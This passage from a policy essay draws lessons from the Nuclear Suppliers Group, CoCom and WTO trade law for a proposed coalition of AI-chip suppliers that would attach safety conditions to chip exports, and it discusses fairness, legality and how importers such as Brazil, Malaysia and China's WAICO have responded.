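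Argentina and Brazil are less clear examples. Both had refused full-scope safeguards for years while developing technology that could have produced material for bombs. They accepted the equivalent in December 1991, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, four months before the NSG made full-scope safeguards a common condition. German companies had sold reactors to both countries, so Germany's 1990 decision probably added pressure. But Dunlap, in a University of Chicago dissertation, finds that the two countries began serious efforts at nuclear cooperation nearly a decade before either returned to democracy. Their improving relations could explain much of the change.

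*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues more broadly that coordination among suppliers slows the spread of nuclear weapons. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get lower prices and weaker conditions. Great powers can stop this by regulating the market, but intense rivalry between them makes this harder. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

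That pattern fits the theory, but ten cases are too few to separate the market's effect from the effects of alliances, the NPT and the end of the Cold War. If Gheorghe is right, rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder for suppliers to enforce a common condition, just as both countries become suppliers of AI chips.

Full-scope safeguards also required little of most buyers. A country that wanted only electricity gave up some secrecy and some of its officials' time. A country that wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb gave up much more, and India and Pakistan refused. Similarly, countries that only run existing AI models would probably accept a safety condition readily, while those trying to lead would probably resist it.

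### The exemption for India

India stayed outside the NPT, tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and built most of its own reactors. By 2008 a uranium shortage was forcing it to run them at about half capacity, so the suppliers' refusal to sell was still doing it serious harm.

The United States then decided it wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer. In July 2007 the two governments announced that they had settled the text of a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported that NSG members failed to approve an exemption for India at a meeting in August 2008. About two weeks later they approved it by consensus. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments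 that had openly opposed the exemption.

In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones, strengthen its export controls and continue its halt to nuclear tests, according to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Supporters could fairly argue that inspectors gained access to more Indian plants than before, and that 34 years of refusal had not made India disarm. But India got nuclear trade while keeping its military reactors closed to inspectors, an option other countries had given up to get the same trade. It could also run civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons.

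The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still lists a "common, non-discriminatory standard" among its goals. Requiring consensus makes a condition hard to repeal, but it does little to stop the most powerful member from winning an exception for a partner. A chip coalition would face this problem from the start, because the United States already relaxes its chip rules for favoured partners such as the UAE.

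### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China exploited the exemption for existing contracts. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after building one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and agreeing to build another. Pakistan does not have the full-scope safeguards that the group's guidelines require, but the guidelines exempt agreements that a supplier made before joining.

China later claimed that its earlier agreement also covered two more reactors at Chashma, which began operating in 2016 and 2017. The United States objected that China had not mentioned them when it joined. China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began in 2024. IAEA inspectors have access to these reactors, but not to the plants that make material for Pakistan's bombs.

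The group could do little about the sales. Its guidelines are not legally binding, each member issues its own licences, and China could block any collective decision against itself. Russia had stretched the other exception in 2001, when it sent fuel to an Indian power plant on safety grounds despite objections from most other members.

Exempting existing contracts could do even more damage with chips. If a new safety condition exempted the long rental contracts that Chinese companies hold in Southeast Asia, some of the chips would be obsolete before the condition applied to them.

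### Programmes that the condition missed

Pakistan obtained much of its bomb technology without a willing supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan stole designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Krause describes how Khan later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea. Conditions on reactor sales could not stop a country from copying stolen designs.

Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards but still ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors checked the material Iraq declared, while Iraqi agents bought ordinary industrial equipment that was not on the suppliers' list. The NSG responded in 1992 with controls on about 65 kinds of "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. In 1997 the IAEA began to strengthen its inspections to detect undeclared work as well. North Korea, which had also accepted safeguards, announced its withdrawal from the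 NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran's case raises doubts about the promise to supply buyers who comply. Iran had a full-scope safeguards agreement when it asked the German company Siemens to finish a power plant at Bushehr in 1991. Germany refused, partly to avoid a conflict with the United States, and Russia eventually took over the work. Suspicion of Iran was reasonable, since it was later found to have hidden enrichment work from inspectors. But buyers could see that meeting the formal condition did not guarantee delivery, and that another member of the club might sell anyway.

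### CoCom and the milling machines

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris in 1949. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. O'Keefe expects that a chip coalition could initially look much like CoCom.

CoCom had no founding treaty and worked by unanimous agreement. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed product to the Soviet bloc had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. National customs officers enforced the decision. In some years of the 1970s, members asked for more than a thousand exceptions, and the committee approved most of them.

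This gave members much more control over one another's sales than NSG members have. But the committee depended on what companies told their own governments. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sent the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The companies got around the controls by describing the equipment as simpler than it was.

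An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials, so the facts did not become public until 1987. The United States then banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. How much the machines helped is disputed, because the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

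The Toshiba case is more relevant to controls on chipmaking equipment than to those on finished chips, because four smuggled EUV machines would matter far more than four smuggled AI servers. It is also a reason to protect whistleblowers, since the early warning came from an employee rather than an inspection.

CoCom's main achievement was probably delay. Western estimates in the 1980s commonly put Soviet microelectronics five to ten years behind the West. The controls account for only part of this gap, because central planning gave Soviet factories little reason to innovate, and Soviet agents stole a great deal of restricted technology. The delay was useful in itself to Western armed forces, but a similar delay would help AI safety only if developers used the extra time to make their models safer.

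Members closed CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. CoCom depended on a shared enemy, and chip suppliers do not all see China as one.

### Six comparisons with AI chips

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 48 governments; 6 to 59 manufacturers of each dual-use product | 17 governments; many manufacturers | One to three companies at many steps |
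| Substitutes | Other sources of electricity; home-built or stolen technology | Soviet products, copies and theft | Chinese, smuggled or rented chips; published models |
| Counting the goods | About 440 power reactors, but also material measured by weight | Thousands of kinds of product | Millions of separate, numbered units |
| Agreed standard | Full-scope safeguards | Lists of restricted goods, with no standard for the buyer's conduct | None for AI development |
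| Inspectorate | IAEA | None | None |
| What buyers get in return | Help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Nothing | Benefits that exist only in proposals |

There are fewer chip suppliers than nuclear suppliers, as Belfield's counts of manufacturers in the table show. This is a clear advantage, because a buyer should have fewer chances to find a company that will ignore the condition. The advantage is smaller when it comes to substitutes. A country denied a reactor could burn coal for power but could not make a bomb with it, whereas a country denied new AI chips could still get some dangerous abilities from published models.

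Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material in some respects, because they are separate items with serial numbers. Plutonium at a processing plant has to be measured in bulk, and some can be left in the pipes. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may process 8,000 kilograms of it a year. If measurements are off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

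Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of knowing what they are looking for. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, they keep accounts of material, take random samples, and concentrate on the stages where a country could readily make weapons. They don't have to judge whether the country's engineers are careful. National regulators are mostly responsible for reactor safety, and a 1994 international convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

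The nuclear precedent supports requiring buyers to declare their largest training runs and let inspectors check for undeclared ones. It offers much less support for requiring developers to make their models safe, which would involve judgements that nuclear suppliers never asked the IAEA to make.

The IAEA began work in 1957 and the NPT took effect in 1970, but nuclear suppliers did not adopt their common supply condition until 1992. By then most buyers had already accepted the inspections as part of a treaty that promised them something in return. In 1995 the treaty's members endorsed the suppliers' condition. Chip suppliers, by contrast, would be asking buyers to accept a new standard, a new inspectorate and a new bargain all at once.

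### Which lessons apply to chips?

Chip suppliers could copy the NSG's rule against undercutting. If one member refuses to sell a dual-use product, the others must consult it before approving a similar sale. The rule needs no treaty or secretariat, and it would address the risk of Samsung taking an order Micron has refused.

Suppliers could also apply the condition to themselves. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are major importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as outsiders, according to the IAEA, although the countries with nuclear weapons do not have to accept full-scope safeguards. A chip coalition that exempted American developers would repeat that exemption, which is the less popular part of the arrangement.

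Chip supply works on a shorter timescale than nuclear supply. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, and its owner needs fuel and parts throughout, so a supplier can spend years negotiating. AI chips lose much of their commercial value within a few years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a buyer replacing its chips after four years gets four times as much for the same money. Suppliers therefore get frequent chances to impose new terms, and a buyer who refuses them soon falls behind.

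Old chips keep working, and a cluster that can train a dangerous model today could still do so in 2030. To cover those chips, suppliers would have to deliver new ones only to buyers who allow inspections of what they already own, a condition like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted for nuclear exports in 1992.

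## Is it fair and lawful for a few states to set the terms?

A chip coalition would be imposing rules on countries that had no part in writing them, whereas nuclear suppliers could point to a treaty that most of their buyers had signed. World trade law also limits what suppliers may demand, and it may protect a safety condition less well than a security condition.

### The case for supplier-set conditions

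Careless AI development can harm people far from the developer. If a model trained in Brazil helped someone engineer a pathogen, the disease could spread to countries with no say over Brazilian law. Whoever supplied the chips would have contributed to that risk and could reasonably have asked the buyer to reduce it.

Adding developers could also make each of them less careful. The Carnegie Endowment described this argument in December 2024, after dozens of interviews about American AI exports. Supporters of the argument think the race between the United States and China already tempts both sides to cut corners, and that a third or fourth competitor would leave everyone even less room for testing.

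No global body could enforce safety rules without the suppliers' help. Even the IAEA cannot block a sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that the IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, and that states decide whether to withhold exports. An international AI agency would probably depend on chip suppliers in the same way. But this argument only shows that suppliers should enforce the rules, and somebody else could write them.

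Supporters can also argue, correctly, that buyers are free to refuse, since no country has a right to another's chips. But a condition works only if it is hard to refuse, so the more effective it is, the less a buyer's consent shows that it is fair. Consent counts for more when the condition is narrow. A country could give up untested frontier training runs without disrupting its hospitals, but it could not easily give up all advanced chips.

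### The case against them

Importers would be accepting rules from countries that already have most of the world's computing power. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites figures that put the United States' share of the performance of the world's AI clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud sites with GPUs. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative deepens importers' dependence and pushes users towards unsupervised providers.

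Safety could also become a pretext for seeking commercial advantage. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that "national security" already has. It quotes a 2025 congressional report, which found that Washington had "sought to sustain US leadership in advanced chips" while slowing China's development of competing technology. This evidence concerns controls on China and doesn't show that a safety condition would be dishonest. But importers would probably judge a new American condition by those earlier controls, especially if it exempted American laboratories.

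### What does trade law forbid?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers it. Under Article XI, members may tax exports but may not prohibit or restrict them through quotas, licences or other measures. Article I requires members to extend any advantage they give one country's buyers to buyers in all member countries. A licence that officials can refuse for exports to Malaysia but not to Japan appears to break both articles, unless an exception applies.

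The United States has itself used Article XI. With the EU and Japan, it challenged China's limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China said it was conserving scarce resources, but it lost in 2014.

China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists claims under Articles I and XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, among others. The two countries began consultations, but by 2026 the case had not reached a panel, the tribunal that hears WTO disputes. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call".

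These rules bind governments, so they normally wouldn't cover a safety condition that Nvidia put in its contracts without any government telling it to.

### The security exception

Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. Two of them might cover chips:

- The action relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
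- The member takes the action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

For decades, governments avoided testing how far this goes. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that favoured Western Europe, warning that almost anything could count as having "war potential". Members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licences broke Article I.

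The United States still holds that each government may decide for itself whether the essential security exception applies. According to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, every panel that has considered this view has rejected it. The first panel to rule, in 2019, checked for itself whether an emergency existed. It then let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the trade measure was a plausible way to protect them.

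| Case | Measure | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | Yes, because of the armed conflict |
| Saudi Arabia – IPRs (2020) | Saudi Arabia kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring local lawyers | Yes, because Saudi Arabia had cut all relations with Qatar |
| | Saudi Arabia did not prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes | No; this did not plausibly protect its security |
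| US – Steel and Aluminium (2022) | The United States taxed imported metals | No; there was no emergency in international relations |
| US – Origin Marking (2022) | The United States made Hong Kong's exporters label goods "China" | No; its concerns about human rights were not grave enough |

Kim (2025), in a Harvard National Security Journal article on American chip subsidies, concludes that WTO panels limit the security exception to war or a complete break in relations. If so, the chip controls would probably fail the exception's emergency test, since the United States and China still trade and hold summits. The Chinese legal scholar 鄂 argues in *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究* (2024) that the controls do not qualify.

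But all the rulings in the table depended on the emergency test. The United States has a better argument under the military test, which is that advanced chips help China modernise its armed forces. China replies that commercial companies trade these chips mainly for civilian uses. Both statements can be true, and the words "directly or indirectly" in that test favour the United States.

### Would a safety condition qualify?

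A safety condition fits Article XXI less easily than a security condition. Suppose the United States refused chips to a Brazilian start-up because Brazil had no law on testing frontier models. The start-up does not supply an army, and there is no emergency between the two countries. A model that could help engineer a pathogen might well threaten essential American security interests, but under the rulings since 2019 that threat alone would not justify the refusal. The Hong Kong ruling is a particular problem because it shows that serious disapproval of another government's conduct need not amount to an emergency.

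Suppliers might do better with Article XX, which allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". They would have to show that a less restrictive measure would not work as well. They also could not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use safety to disguise a restriction on trade.

A dispute about shrimp shows how this might work. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to fit their nets with escape devices for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under another part of Article XX, which covers conservation, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had given some longer to comply than others. It had also refused countries'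 applications without a hearing, written reasons or a chance to appeal.

The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were as effective as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules against a challenge from Malaysia. A government can therefore sometimes make trade depend on another country's laws if it does so fairly. The case is an imperfect precedent for chips because it concerned imports rather than exports. Turtles were also already drowning in nets, while many of the dangers of frontier AI are still predictions.

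Article XXI also protects actions members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. In 2004 the Security Council required all states to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI would give a safety condition much firmer legal support, but the United States and China could each veto it.

#### Who could enforce a ruling?

The United States has little to fear from losing a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute. It has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, leaving it unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did after losing disputes over its metal tariffs and its origin-labeling rules for Hong Kong goods.

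America's partners have less protection from legal challenge. The EU, Japan, Brazil and China, among others, have agreed to use a substitute appeal system with one another. If the Netherlands or Japan enforced an unlawful condition, Brazil could obtain a binding ruling and eventually the right to retaliate against that country's exports. The legal risk of an American-led condition would therefore fall mostly on the smaller suppliers.

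### How have importers responded?

No importer has had to respond to a real safety condition, but their reactions to other chip rules suggest what they would object to.

The EU objected to unequal access. When the AI Diffusion Rule put some EU countries in the top tier and others in the middle one, two members of the European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to bring its technology security rules into line with American ones. The United States promised in return to try to make such sales easier. The EU evidently accepts security conditions when it gets something for them.

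Malaysia has also cooperated on security. When it introduced its permits for American AI chips in July 2025, its trade ministry said it would not tolerate the use of Malaysia for illicit trade. A year later, Malaysia joined China's new AI organisation. A country can help Washington catch smugglers and still want another source of technology.

Brazil and India have put more emphasis on access. Prime Minister Modi told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that good governance included access for all, especially for poorer countries short of computing power. In July 2025, President Lula said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Brazil, India, China and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose leaders called in 2025 for global AI governance centred on the United Nations.

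The Gulf governments mainly negotiated for chips, through the investment agreements described earlier. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East linked the relaxed chip rules for the UAE to the country's support during the conflict with Iran. If that link is real, a Brazilian official would have good reason to doubt that developing AI carefully is the way to get chips.

#### China's alternative

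China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) reports that India is not among them.

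The day after the signing, Xi Jinping warned against stretching the idea of national security in AI and criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

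China also invited the European Commission to join its AI agreement, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays a report from Brussels. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, and no EU country was among the original signatories of China's agreement.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as cooperation, global governance and "beneficial, safe and fair" development. None of these aims obliges members to test models or admit inspectors. China doesn't have enough of its own chips for WAICO to replace Nvidia's. WAICO's appeal is political, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

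WAICO could still complicate a safety condition by writing its own standards. If Indonesia met them, the chip suppliers would have to decide whether those standards were good enough. If the suppliers rejected strict standards because China helped to write them, that would strongly suggest that safety was not their real concern.

### Making the conditions easier to accept

Published criteria would let a buyer know in advance what it had to do, and make political favours harder to hide. But they take time to negotiate, and suppliers would need to revise them as models improved. They also help evaders, since a developer could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations if extra tests began there. Suppliers could keep some discretion to investigate such cases, but buyers would then be less certain of what was required.

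**A right of appeal** would protect buyers from mistakes, but holding back the whole order during an appeal could punish an innocent buyer for months, and delivering all of it could let a guilty one train the model in dispute. For a large order, delivering only the first batch of 5,000 H100s suggested earlier would be a reasonable compromise if every appeal had to end within six months, before the buyer could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips.

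**Guaranteed supply** would answer the complaint that a buyer can meet the conditions and still get no chips. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have pledged not to "impede bona fide civil transactions", according to a WTO publication, but a buyer cannot enforce that pledge. A stronger guarantee might set a delivery date and require compensation for delay. During a shortage, suppliers would have to reserve chips for compliant buyers and make others wait. They would also be somewhat less free to stop sales over unrelated disputes, though they would still need an exception for smuggling.

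**Regional certification** would give importers a part in applying the rules. Gomes proposes authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the South American bloc Mercosur to verify compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. Smaller countries could share experts and equipment instead of each building its own inspectorate.

Setting up these authorities could take years, and Gomes's version relies partly on chips that can report their own use, which are not yet widely available. An authority could start sooner by checking documents and testing models. But it might be as lenient as a national regulator, so suppliers would again need to repeat a sample of its tests, and developers could look for the most lenient region. ASEAN would also find it harder to reach the consensus it works by, because five of its members signed China's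 agreement while Singapore signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

Gomes would also require several parties to approve any remote restriction on a chip, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. The voting rule would affect how often they act. If five governments each have an independent 80 per cent chance of voting to act against a violator, they will act about a third of the time when all must agree, but 94 per cent of the time when three votes are enough. Real governments often vote with their allies, so the gap would probably be smaller. Penalties could also increase in stages, from extra monitoring to suspension and finally export restrictions. This would be fairer to a buyer that made an honest mistake, but would give a dishonest one more time.

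Holding developers in supplier countries to the same safety rules as those in importing countries would do the most to make the terms fair and lawful. If OpenAI and a Brazilian start-up had to pass the same tests, importers would have less reason to suspect a commercial motive, and a WTO panel would have less reason to find a disguised restriction on trade. But American developers would have to delay some releases, and the standard would probably be weaker than one written only for foreigners, because the US government would first have to accept it for its own companies.
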